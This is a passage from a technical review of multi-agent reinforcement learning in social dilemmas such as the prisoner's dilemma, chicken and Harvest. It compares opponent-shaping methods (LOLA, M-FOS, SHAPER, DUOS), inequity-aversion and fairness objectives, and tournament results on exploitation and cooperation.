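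Lee and colleagues train a learning rule with the submodular payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0) against naive learners, fixed strategies and copies of itself. But when two copies play each other, both receive credit for their average reward. This gives them a direct incentive to cooperate, so their success would not show that selfish extortion leads to cooperation.

In Chicken, the first step of the mechanism is missing because an exploiter has no reason to develop reciprocity. It can go straight every round, since the learner's best reply is to swerve. If two agents that have learned to do this meet, neither agent's strategy rewards the other for swerving.

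### Mistakes can start a cycle of retaliation

In-context adaptation can also make cooperation less stable. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies agents that judge from an opponent's moves whether its intentions are hostile. Errors sometimes cause agents to make moves they did not intend.

Such errors cause only temporary disruption against a fixed tit-for-tat player. But when both agents infer intentions, an error can lead one to believe the other is hostile and retaliate. The other correctly recognises the retaliation as hostile and retaliates too, and the pair can move from cooperation to lasting conflict.

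Weis and colleagues use a different method and a game without execution errors, so this result is not a failed replication of theirs. It does identify a risk for any pair of agents that adapt to each other during a game, because the responsiveness that lets one agent draw the other into cooperation also lets a mistaken defection spread.

### Groups of three to five

With more than two players, an agent can cooperate with some and exploit others. Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, tested groups of three to five agents, some of them naive learners and some "shapers" trained to influence how others learn. The results varied by game:

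- In the prisoner's dilemma, total reward was highest when about a third of the group were shapers. When shapers became the majority, it fell because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily.
- In snowdrift, where one player's cooperation is enough to clear the road, more shapers increased total reward. They coordinated on which naive learner to exploit.
- In a stag hunt and a shared-resource game that both required several cooperators, adding shapers generally did not help. The exception was a group of three with two shapers, where one shaper cooperated and the other defected.

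The training method limits the comparison with mutual extortion. Souly and colleagues used an evolutionary search that selected whole groups of shapers by their combined reward, which favored shapers that worked as a team. Even so, the shapers often failed to coordinate in larger groups. Independently trained shapers would also have to settle which of them would cooperate while another defected, and the one that cooperated would lose reward without sharing in the defector's gain.

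## View four: unequal outcomes come from training agents only on their own reward

According to the fourth view, outcomes are unequal because agents are trained only on their own reward. Such an agent has no reason to avoid taking far more than another agent, or to give up a little so that both can earn more. In the first three views, agents also try to earn as much as they can for themselves, and the views differ only over what decides who earns more. Proponents of the fourth view argue that developers should instead train agents on an objective that also counts other agents' rewards, or the differences between agents' rewards.

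### Unequal harvests on a shared map

Perolat and colleagues gave early evidence of what selfish training does in an environment richer than a matrix game. Their agents, each a separate deep Q-learner, move around a map and collect apples. Apples grow back faster where more remain nearby, and if the agents strip a patch bare, it does not recover until the next episode. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps.

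An agent trained alone learned to harvest sustainably, but groups of agents went through three phases. For about 900 episodes they harvested clumsily, and apples stayed plentiful. They then became skilled enough to strip the map, and at the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, total reward recovered because the agents had learned to shoot one another, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment and made the apples last longer.

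Perolat and colleagues compared four maps using the equality score based on the Gini coefficient. Twelve agents with identical abilities had much more unequal rewards when walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance. The first agent to learn to keep others out of a region could take most of the reward for a long time. Its lead eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but lasted if one region had denser apples. On maps with several entrances or no inner walls, learning early gave no such advantage.

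Little of this inequality is exploitation in the sense of one agent profiting from another's cooperation. In a related experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others, who depleted the rest of the map. The study shows that selfish learners can waste a resource and divide it unequally, but it did not test whether a different objective would prevent either outcome.

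### Penalties for being ahead and for being behind

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the objective. They used a formula from behavioural economics in which an agent dislikes unequal rewards:

U(i) = r(i) − [α/(N − 1)] × Σ max(r(j) − r(i), 0) − [β/(N − 1)] × Σ max(r(i) − r(j), 0)

Here r(i) is agent i's own reward, N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all the other agents j. The weight α sets the penalty for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and β sets the penalty for earning more, which they compare to guilt.

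In a two-player matrix game, the penalties change only T and S, because the players earn the same after mutual cooperation or mutual defection. T falls by β(T − S), and S falls by α(T − S). With the standard payoffs, a β above 0.4 lowers T from 5 to below 3, so the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, and the game becomes a stag hunt. No value of α can do this, because α only penalizes earning less than the other player, and defecting on a cooperator still yields 5.

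Much smaller penalties are enough to remove the lasting exploitation described in the first view. That exploitation requires greed (T − R) to exceed fear (P − S). The next table applies Fujimoto and Kaneko's conditions to two naive learners that both use the adjusted payoffs.

| | No penalty | Ahead, β = 0.2 | Behind, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted (T, R, P, S) | (5, 3, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 1, 0) | (5, 3, 1, −1) |
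| Greed and fear | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Mutual cooperation is stable if forgiveness is below | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Mutual defection is stable if reciprocity is below | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Either penalty makes greed and fear equal, so no unequal resting point is stable. In general, this happens when α + β reaches (T + S − R − P)/(T − S), so a higher temptation requires larger penalties. But the last two rows show that both penalties make mutual cooperation and mutual defection easier to sustain, so agents that dislike inequality may still end up defecting against each other.

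### Which penalty stops free-riding

In games with many steps, agents collect rewards at different times, so comparing them at a single moment would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues gave each agent a running total that fades with time and applied the formula to these totals. All the agents could see one another's totals. The experiments used groups of five in two games:

- In Cleanup, as in CleanUp-lite, apples grow only if somebody cleans the water supply, which earns the cleaner nothing.
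- In Harvest, as in the earlier apple game, each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group does better if everyone leaves some apples to regrow.

In both games, an agent could pay 1 to fine another agent 50.

The penalty for being ahead worked best in Cleanup. An agent picking apples while others cleaned could reduce its lead fastest by cleaning, because cleaning produced apples for the others. In groups where all five agents had this penalty, two came to clean consistently, and total reward rose well above that of selfish learners.

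This required most of the group to have the penalty. The formula averages over all the other agents, so a free-rider among four cooperators is penalized for its lead over all four. If only one of the other four cooperates, the free-rider leads only that one, and its penalty is a quarter as large. Free-riding therefore brings a large penalty only when most others already cooperate.

In Harvest, the penalty for being behind was more effective, and giving it to one agent out of five was enough. That agent fined those who took too many apples, which made overharvesting immediately unprofitable. But the group lost a large part of its harvest to the fines. This penalty did not help in Cleanup, because fining a free-rider does not directly make cleaning more attractive.

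Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalties for inequality, and the benefits disappeared. This complicates the case against selfish objectives. Part of the original problem was that agents could not connect an action with a cost that came much later, and an immediate penalty gave them an earlier signal of that cost. A selfish agent that was better at predicting distant costs might need a smaller penalty.

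Another experiment shows that penalizing agents for being behind can also make them destructive. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer could press a button that destroyed the other's remaining apples. Agents trained with the penalty pressed it, while selfish learners ignored it because it gave them no reward.

### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

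Willis and colleagues asked how far an agent's objective has to move away from self-interest. Each agent kept a share of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. They started with agents trained selfishly and lowered the share each one kept until the group earned as much as a group trained on total reward. They call the largest share that achieves this the game's self-interest level.

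In a seven-agent version of Harvest, the level was between 0.29 and 0.33. Average total reward was 295 when agents kept 0.33 of their own reward and 540 when they kept 0.29. In the seven-agent Clean Up game, the level was between 0.25 and 0.29. At 0.25, each of the six other agents receives an eighth of an agent's reward, so an agent values an apple it picks twice as much as one that another agent picks. Agents can therefore cooperate while remaining partly selfish.

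This solves the problem of low total reward, but equality depends on whether agents actually transfer reward to each other. After training with shared rewards in Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. If agents actually transfer reward at the 0.25 level and the other six pick equally, the cleaner receives 12.5 per cent of the total and each picker 14.6 per cent. If developers use the shared rewards only as a training signal, the cleaner receives nothing. It would then have learned to be exploited, and could do better by picking apples itself.

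### A learner with two goals

McAvoy and colleagues designed a rule that pursues total reward only while the rewards are roughly equal. They call it fairness-mediated team learning. Like their selfish learner, it starts with a random memory-one strategy and improves it by trial and error:

1. It changes a probability in its strategy by a random amount of up to 0.1.
2. It compares both players' payoffs before and after the change, with the opponent's strategy held fixed.
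3. It chooses a goal at random. With probability ω, the goal is to raise the two players' total payoff. Otherwise, it is to reduce the gap between them.
4. It keeps the change only if it serves the chosen goal.

The probability ω depends on the current payoff gap:

ω = exp(−gap²/(2σ²))

The constant σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. In the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, McAvoy and colleagues set it to 0.1, which gives these values:

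| Payoff gap per round | Chance of pursuing total payoff | Chance of pursuing equality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Suppose both players always defect. Their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner tries to raise the total and starts to cooperate occasionally. If it cooperates in 5 per cent of rounds and the opponent never does, it loses an average of 0.05 per round, the opponent gains 0.10, and the gap between their payoffs is 0.15. The fair learner then pursues equality about two thirds of the time. If it cooperates in 10 per cent of rounds, it pursues equality almost always, which limits how much it gives to an opponent that never cooperates in return.

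The fair learner can gain some influence over its opponent by making these small gifts conditional on how the opponent behaves. Once cooperation is the best reply to the fair learner's strategy, a selfish opponent cooperates more, and the two move towards full cooperation. In the simulations, pairs with one fair learner almost always escaped mutual defection this way, whereas two selfish learners never did.

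The results were similar when the learners started from random strategies. Most pairs with one fair learner reached mutual cooperation, compared with about 6 per cent of selfish pairs.

Both goals, equality and a high total payoff, are necessary. McAvoy and colleagues tested three simpler rules against a selfish learner. A learner that optimized only for equality usually got equal but low payoffs. One that combined equality with its own payoff did about as well as a selfish learner. One that optimized only for total payoff tended to cooperate in every round while its opponent defected. Defecting would have raised its own payoff from −1 to 0 per round but lowered the total from 1 to 0, so it kept cooperating.

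### Taking turns as a fair outcome

When T + S exceeds 2R, the fair and efficient outcome is harder to find. In the (9, 3, 0, −1) game, taking turns defecting earns each player an average of 4 per round, compared with 3 if both always cooperate, but the players have to coordinate on who defects in which round.

Selfish pairs typically failed to cooperate in this game, but pairs with one fair learner usually learned to alternate. The fair learner came to favor alternation over constant cooperation because alternating raises the total payoff and leaves no gap between the players' average payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues did not tell it which was better.

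Taking turns is fair only over a long enough period, because one player earns 10 more than the other in each round of this game. If agents applied Hughes and colleagues' penalties to each round separately, alternating would give them an adjusted payoff of 4 − 5(α + β). If α + β exceeds 0.2, this is less than the 3 they would get from constant cooperation, so they would prefer constant cooperation even though it earns both of them less.

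Running totals reduce this problem. If a total keeps 90 per cent of its value from one round to the next, the gap between the totals of two players who take turns settles at about 5.3. If one player always exploits the other, the gap approaches 100. In the long run, the penalty for lasting exploitation is therefore about nineteen times the penalty for taking turns.

An equality score based on final rewards is the same whether agents swap roles every round or only once, halfway through the game. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) proposes measures of alternation to assess fairness over time.

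Taking turns also solves the problem of unequal roles in chicken. In games where taking turns is best, two selfish learners already tend to earn the highest possible total, but one may take most of it. Adding a fair learner removes the inequality and leaves the total about the same.

### When selfish learning dies out

McAvoy and colleagues then simulated a large population in which each individual used either selfish or fair learning and the rule with the higher average payoff became more common.

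In the donation game, the result depended on how long the pairs had to learn before their payoffs counted. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning took over, because the fair learner's early gifts had not yet produced any cooperation. With slightly more steps, either rule could take over if it was common enough at the start. With more than about 60, fair learning spread even if only one individual in a thousand used it at first.

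A fair learner never earned more than a selfish opponent in the same match, in any of the games. Fair learning spread anyway because fair learners earned more against selfish opponents than selfish learners did. In the donation game, most pairs of selfish learners earned about 0 each, while a fair learner and a selfish learner paired together each earned close to 1.

When agents had enough time to learn, selfish learning also died out in the other prisoner's dilemmas, in the stag hunt, and in chicken when constant cooperation is better than taking turns. It could survive in chicken when taking turns is best. With payoffs of (5, 2, 0, 1), for example, a selfish learner might earn 5 in half of its pairs and 1 in the other half, for an average of 3, the same as it would get by taking turns. Selection by average payoff does not penalise inequality, so fair learning has no advantage.

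McAvoy and colleagues chose σ separately for each game, mostly by testing which value gave the fair learner the highest payoff against a selfish opponent. This tuning favours the fair rule, though they report similar results with σ fixed at 0.25 in all the main games.

### Whether fairness invites exploitation

One objection is that an agent that cares about others is easy to take advantage of. Hughes and colleagues concede that their agents with a penalty for being ahead are "quite exploitable".

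*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tested the objection in groups of sixteen agents. Each agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of (4, 3, 1, 0). Some agents learned from their own payoff, and others from a moral reward, such as the pair's total payoff, the equality of the two payoffs, or a penalty for defecting on an agent that had just cooperated. Other agents were malicious, including some rewarded for every defection. Each group had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types.

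The agents with prosocial rewards generally earned less from the game than the selfish and malicious ones. Those penalised for defecting on cooperators did worst. They learned to choose partners who had just defected, because they could not incur the penalty with such partners. They still cooperated, and their partners exploited them. They could have earned more by defecting, but their training reward did not include the game's payoffs.

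The selfish agent's behaviour depended on which prosocial type was in the majority. Its cooperation fell to about 10 per cent in the second half of training when most agents maximised total payoff, but it learned to cooperate almost 40 per cent of the time when most agents valued equality. An agent that values equality has a reason to respond to defection by defecting, whereas one that values total payoff prefers being exploited to mutual defection.

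Agents that valued only equality never learned to cooperate fully, because mutual defection satisfied them as well as mutual cooperation did. This matches McAvoy and colleagues' result for a similar learner. Exploitation is therefore a serious problem for agents that are kind whatever others do, and a smaller one for agents that stop giving when rewards become unequal.

Fairness-mediated team learning also limits how much a more sophisticated exploiter can gain. An opponent that knew the rule could still gain a little by keeping its lead small. In the donation game, it could defect in one round out of thirty against a fair learner that always cooperates, which would raise its own payoff from 1 to 1.03 and lower the learner's to 0.93. Even at this gap of 0.1, the learner would already try to close the gap in about two updates out of five.

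Against a fixed extortioner, the fair learner does not learn to cooperate fully, because equal payoffs are possible only if both players always defect. Human players similarly often refuse unfair shares. The fair learner avoids most of the inequality but gives up the extra reward that a selfish learner would accept. McAvoy and colleagues did not test the fair learner against an opponent that learns to shape others during play.

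### Equal rewards can be the wrong target

All these methods treat a difference in reward as a sign that an agent has behaved selfishly. This works if the agents have the same abilities and payoffs, but *Fairness over Equality* shows how it fails when these differ.

Its simplest example is a game called Coins, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. Normally, an agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The agents cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour. In the asymmetric version, one agent earns 1.5 per coin and the other earns 0.5. The high earner loses 3 when the low earner takes one of its coins, and the low earner loses 1 in the reverse case.

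If both agents cooperate and collect the same number of coins, the high earner still gets three times as much reward. If an agent is trained to reduce inequality, its fairness term penalizes this gap. When the low earner takes one of the high earner's coins, it gains 0.5 and the high earner loses 3, which narrows the gap by 3.5. The fairness term therefore rewards the low earner for defecting against an agent that has cooperated.

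Similar problems appeared in a ten-agent version of Harvest, where five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Hughes and colleagues' penalties for being behind were so large that the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. The study also tested social value orientation, which rewards an agent for keeping the ratio between its own and others' rewards near a target. With equality as the target, the low earners learned to aim their beams at the high earners, since removing them reduced the gap.

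Two other versions gave the agents different abilities instead of different rewards. In one, half the harvesters had a wider beam. The original penalties raised everyone's reward above that of selfish learners but widened the gap between the two types.

The proposed correction has three parts:

- Each agent's running total is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, where 0 is the lowest total it has had so far and 1 is the highest. Agents then compare how well they are doing by their own standards.
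- Agents with more influence over the environment can have a larger weight on fairness. In Coins, the weight was 12 for the high earner and 4 for the low earner.
- Agents no longer see everyone's rewards. They exchange estimates with agents in view and pass on what they have learned about the rest.

With the corrected penalties, both agents in the unequal Coins game learned to collect only their own coins, and did so faster than with the original method. Selfish learners took every coin they could and averaged about zero, because the harm they did each other cancelled out their gains. In Harvest, the low earners stopped singling out the high earners, and the gap between agents with wide and normal beams closed. These results come from ten training runs per method. The experiments changed all three parts together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

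Rescaling could also make an exploited agent look well off, a weakness that these experiments do not test. It measures an agent's reward against that agent's own past rewards, so an agent that others have always exploited has a low maximum, and a slightly better round than usual could put it near 1. Besides removing natural differences between agents, rescaling may therefore remove differences created by exploitation.

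Agents still need some information about others' rewards, which may be private. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies whether agents can cooperate without observing each other's rewards.

### Which standard, and who would use it

Researchers disagree about what a fair agent should aim for, and the choice matters in the unequal Coins game. Equal reward favours the low earner taking the other's coins, while equal success relative to each agent's own range favours leaving the other's coins alone. Total reward rises by 0.5 whether the low earner collects its own coin or the high earner takes it, even though in the second case the high earner gains 1.5 and the low earner loses 1.

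It is also unclear how often selfish training causes unfair outcomes. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes Q-learners that divide a sum in the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse an offer. These agents learn only from their own rewards, but they generally reach fairer divisions when they give more weight to past experience and future reward. The prospect of better offers later encourages responders to refuse low ones. Selfish learners can therefore reach fair outcomes when the weaker side has an effective way to refuse.

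An agent's owner also has to choose to deploy a fair agent, and may care only about the agent's reward. In the donation game, even such an owner has a reason to choose fairness-mediated team learning if the agents have enough time to learn, because it earns more than selfish learning whichever of the two rules the other agent uses. But an owner who judges an agent by its first 20 updates would choose selfish learning.

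In chicken with turn-taking, a fair agent would earn its owner about as much on average as an agent trained only on its own reward, with less variation between matches. A cautious owner might prefer the fair agent, but an owner with thousands of agents would have little reason to care. Fairness would most benefit the agents that end up in the worse role, and owners cannot know in advance whether theirs will be among them.

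## Does exploiting learners pay against a mix of opponents?

An agent that exploits naive learners might appeal to an owner who cares only about reward, but it won't necessarily earn a high average reward across everyone it plays. Some opponents will be harder to exploit, and an agent can earn more than its opponent while still earning little.

A strategy can win many matches and still rank low overall, as the extortioner that came 200th in Knight and colleagues' tournament did. Tit-for-tat won no matches and came 69th.

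| Strategy | Rank | Average payoff per round | Matches won | Rounds in mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Extortioner with a slope of 2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| Unconditional defection | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

The highest-ranking strategies were trained for total payoff. They extorted weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. Agents that learn during play would also need to tell opponents apart.

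### From one anticipated step to a whole training run

LOLA, the first widely known algorithm for opponent shaping, looks one step ahead. Where a naive learner raises its expected reward V(θ, φ) against the opponent's current policy, a LOLA agent raises its expected reward after the opponent's next update:

V(θ, φ + Δφ), where Δφ = η × (gradient of W(θ, φ) with respect to φ)

W is the opponent's expected reward and η is its step size. This adds to the naive update a term that multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in φ by how much the agent's policy can alter the direction in which φ moves. The agent therefore gives up some immediate reward if doing so turns the opponent's next step in a direction that benefits the agent.

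Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with the payoffs (0, −1, −2, −3). LOLA earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54, but two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. A LOLA agent therefore did better against a copy of itself than against an opponent it could exploit. A version that anticipated a LOLA update instead of a naive one earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than LOLA earned against itself.

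M-FOS, introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), looks much further ahead by treating an opponent's whole training run as one long game. Each move in this game is the choice of a policy for the next repeated prisoner's dilemma. Like Meulemans and colleagues' agents, an M-FOS agent maximises its total reward over the whole series, but it also chooses a new policy for each repeated game, using a neural network that takes both players' latest policies as input. The network learns by trial and error over many such training runs, so it needs no formula for how the opponent learns.

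With the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments, M-FOS earned −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which earned −2.14. A fixed extortioner cannot hold a learner below the mutual defection payoff (−2 here) for long, but M-FOS did so by repeatedly changing its policy. It played much like tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The learner made only one small update after each game, so it was always responding to a policy that M-FOS had already replaced.

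Lu and colleagues also tested an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and play the best reply. M-FOS then earned −0.71, and its policies came close to the extortionate strategies that Press and Dyson had described ten years earlier.

M-FOS earned more than the mutual cooperation payoff against every other algorithm in that study. But Lu and colleagues trained it against each opponent before scoring it, so these results don't show how a single policy would do against a mix of opponents.

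Shapers can do very badly against each other in their version of chicken. Each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. LOLA earned 0.94 per round against a naive learner by going straight. Against its own copy it earned −85.96 per round, which means the two crashed in about 86 per cent of rounds.

### Shapers trained only on naive learners

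*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi et al., 2023) simplifies M-FOS into a method called SHAPER. SHAPER uses a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one game to the next and resets it only at the end of the opponent's training run. This lets the network detect how the opponent's behaviour changes during training.

SHAPER exploited naive learners almost completely. In a prisoner's dilemma where the exploiter could earn at most 0 and the exploited player at least −3, SHAPER earned −0.1 and the learner −2.8. In the same test, M-FOS earned −0.6 and the learner −2.3. These learners, too, would have earned more by always defecting.

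Khan and colleagues also used a larger game, in which agents walk around a map collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When two agents interact, the mix of coins each one holds determines how likely it is to cooperate. SHAPER earned 22.4 per episode against a naive learner, which earned 21.5. M-FOS earned only 15.5 against a naive learner, which earned 23.9. SHAPER did better than M-FOS mainly by making cooperation more common. It picked up most of the defect coins early, which left the learner with cooperate coins.

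A shaper's success against naive learners was a poor predictor of how it would do with an unfamiliar shaper. Khan and colleagues trained the shapers only with naive learners, then paired them with each other. Two copies of SHAPER earned about 16.5 each, and two copies of M-FOS about 16.3. When SHAPER met M-FOS, SHAPER earned 7.3 and M-FOS 5.1, an average not much higher than the 5.6 that naive learners earned when paired with each other.

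### DUOS, a learned update rule

The most detailed test so far is Lee and colleagues' tournament of November 2026. Its main entrant is DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). In DUOS, one small network holds the agent's policy and another, which stays fixed after training, determines how to change that policy, whereas SHAPER's learning takes place inside the network that chooses its moves.

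The agent plays matches of 20 rounds. After each match, the updating network receives five sets of numbers, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each set records how often the situation arose, how often the opponent then cooperated, how likely the agent was to cooperate, and its average payoff. The network also receives the agent's own payoff matrix and retains information from earlier matches. It does not receive the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

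The network then raises or lowers the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. After each match, it can change the log-odds of cooperating (the logarithm of the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting) by at most 1, which would take a probability from 0.5 to 0.73.

Lee and colleagues trained the updating network to maximise reward over a "lifetime" of 100 matches that begins with a random policy. They added noise to its suggested changes, ran four lifetimes from the same starting point, and reinforced the changes that led to more reward than in the other three. Training had two stages:

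- At first, 40 per cent of the weight was on lifetimes against a copy of DUOS and 40 per cent on lifetimes against naive learners. Agents that almost always cooperated and agents that almost always defected had 10 per cent each.
- In six further rounds, the researchers trained a new opponent to exploit the current version of DUOS, then trained DUOS against a mixture that included these exploiters.

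The second stage made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where the average score was 2.16 before it and 2.18 after it.

### How the changing policy works on a naive learner

With payoffs of (5, 3, 1, 0), DUOS and a naive learner each cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent.

Lee and colleagues then replayed these lifetimes with DUOS playing its frozen final policy in every match. The same learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1 per cent of rounds.

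| | DUOS keeps changing | DUOS frozen at its final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward in the last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's average reward over the lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Learner's average reward over the lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

DUOS's final policy exploits a cooperator but gives a learner little incentive to start cooperating. Its earlier policies must have provided that incentive, which DUOS then removed before the learner could adjust. In the extortion described by Press and Dyson, by contrast, a fixed strategy keeps rewarding cooperation. DUOS also earned more in the last match than 4.33, the limit for a fixed strategy against an opponent that protects itself.

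Calculated from the two cooperation rates, the learner's payoff in the last match was only about 0.56, so the learner would have done better by always defecting. This kind of exploitation depends on the learner reacting slowly, and 50 matches may be too few to show whether it would last.

### First place with two wins out of eight

The prisoner's dilemma tournament had nine entrants. Besides DUOS, a naive learner, SHAPER and two versions of M-FOS, it included:

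- LOLA-OM, which estimates the opponent's policy from its moves and then applies LOLA
- POLA-OM, a later refinement of LOLA that estimates the policy in a similar way
- Reciprocator, which shapes opponents through rewards tied to their returns
- a reconstruction of COALA-PG, the method that Meulemans and colleagues used to study mutual extortion

Each pair played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches. An entrant's score was its average reward per round, with every opponent counting equally and games against its own copies left out.

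| Opponent | DUOS's reward | Opponent's reward | Opponent's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1.64 |
| LOLA-OM | 2.58 | 2.76 | 1.96 |
| Reciprocator | 2.53 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 | 1.94 |
| M-FOS, using the record of play | 1.83 | 2.09 | 1.73 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| COALA-PG | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.54 |
| POLA-OM | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.79 |

DUOS had the highest overall score, 2.18, although six of its eight opponents outscored it head to head. These defeats were narrow, the largest being by 0.27 to M-FOS. The payoff gap in this game is five times the difference in cooperation rates, so DUOS's cooperation rate in that match was about 5 percentage points higher than M-FOS's.

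More importantly, these pairs earned more than most pairs of shapers. M-FOS and SHAPER earned 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, but 2.00 and 2.13 against DUOS. An entrant's score depends on its own reward, not its margin over its opponent, so an entrant that loses to LOLA-OM by 2.58 to 2.76 scores higher than one that beats a stubborn opponent by 1.5 to 1.

Based on the published results, DUOS would have come first even without its large gains against the naive learner. If it had earned only 3 from that learner, the payoff for mutual cooperation, its overall score would have been 2.06, still ahead of LOLA-OM's 1.96. Exploiting the learner instead of cooperating with it added only 0.12 to DUOS's overall score. If both opponents that DUOS outscored are removed from the tournament, it still comes first, with 1.83 to LOLA-OM's 1.68, even though it loses every remaining pairing.

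M-FOS depended much more on the naive learner than LOLA-OM did. It earned 3.88 from that opponent and an average of 1.63 from the rest, while LOLA-OM earned 2.90 and 1.83. LOLA-OM finished slightly ahead overall because naive learners made up only one eighth of the opponents. If their share had been above about 17 per cent, M-FOS would have finished ahead. DUOS would score higher than both at any share, because it earned more than either from the naive learner and from the others.

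### Winning and scoring in other games

The tournament also covered chicken, the stag hunt, the Coin Game and matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

| Game | Pairings in which DUOS outscored its opponent | DUOS's rank by overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 of 8 | 1st of 9 |
| Chicken | 2 of 6 | 3rd of 7 |
| Stag hunt | 6 of 6 | 5th of 7 |
| Matching pennies | 6 of 6 | 2nd of 7 |
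| Coin Game | 2 of 4 | 3rd of 5 |

In the stag hunt, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns less by outscoring its partner than by cooperating. It can outscore its partner only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, which earns it 3 instead of the 4 each would get if both hunted stag. DUOS, still using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, outscored every partner but came fifth overall.

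In chicken, with payoffs of (4, 3, 0, 1), M-FOS and SHAPER learned to go straight. Each earned about 3.9 per round against a naive learner, which swerved. Against each other they earned 0.06 and 0.26, because both went straight and crashed in nearly every round. DUOS did not swerve for them either, and earned about 0.1 against each. M-FOS and SHAPER also had the two lowest scores against their own copies. M-FOS came last overall, while the naive learner came second. The naive learner scored far less than either of them when they met, but it still earned almost 1 per round by swerving.

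Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS on chicken itself and tested it in a smaller tournament without SHAPER. This version swerved for M-FOS, and its overall score rose from 1.81 to 2.11. But its rank fell from first to third because swerving helped its opponents even more, with M-FOS's score rising from 1.60 to 2.31. Which version an owner would prefer therefore depends on whether they want reward or the top rank.

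### Copies of DUOS, and the Coin Game

Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds over a lifetime of the prisoner's dilemma, and in 99.8 per cent by the end. They earned 2.93 each. Copies from separate training runs did about as well together. So the same rule exploits a naive learner and cooperates with itself, without any label identifying its opponent.

M-FOS gives better evidence than DUOS on whether selfish learning can produce such cooperation, because copies of DUOS shared credit in training. In another version of M-FOS training, each agent sought only its own reward, starting against naive learners and gradually moving to play against other M-FOS agents. Consistent with the third view, pairs trained this way earned 2.99 in the prisoner's dilemma, slightly more than copies of DUOS.

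DUOS did not learn to shape its opponents in the Coin Game. The game has too many situations for the rule to make separate changes in each, so Lee and colleagues used a simpler form. After each episode, it could only multiply an ordinary learning update by a factor between −1 and 1. The factors it learned were all between 0.99 and 1.00, so it was effectively a plain independent learner. It earned 0.048 per step, compared with 0.334 for SHAPER and 0.194 for M-FOS.

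The Coin Game may be a poor test of shaping. Khan and colleagues found that trained agents could hold back a new learner by reaching every coin first. They also found that a shaper without memory did as well as SHAPER, because the positions of the agents and coins often show who has just defected. Neither DUOS's failure there nor its results in games with only two actions is much evidence about whether it could work in larger games.

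### What the tournament leaves open

The entrants had unequal access to information. M-FOS, the naive learner and Reciprocator received the opponent's policy after each match. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM knew both players' payoffs, and Reciprocator could play 2,048 practice matches before each update. DUOS had none of these advantages, so extra information can't explain its lead. The unequal access could still make comparisons among the other entrants misleading.

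A larger problem is that DUOS had trained against copies of itself, fixed strategies and purpose-built exploiters, whereas M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners. The tournament also left out the M-FOS agents that had learned to cooperate with each other. The results may therefore reflect DUOS's varied training opponents more than its particular kind of rule.

Several rivals may also have been weaker than their inventors intended. Lee and colleagues checked each method against its original results before the tournament:

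- SHAPER fell slightly short in the prisoner's dilemma, averaging 2.97 against a target of 3.15, but they entered it anyway.
- COALA-PG has no released code. Their reconstruction learned to shape naive learners but failed to reproduce training in a mixed population, so they entered a version trained only on naive learners.
- Advantage Alignment and LOQA, two newer shaping methods, failed their checks and did not take part.

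COALA-PG's last place is therefore not evidence against the third view, which relies on the mixed training that the reconstruction could not reproduce.

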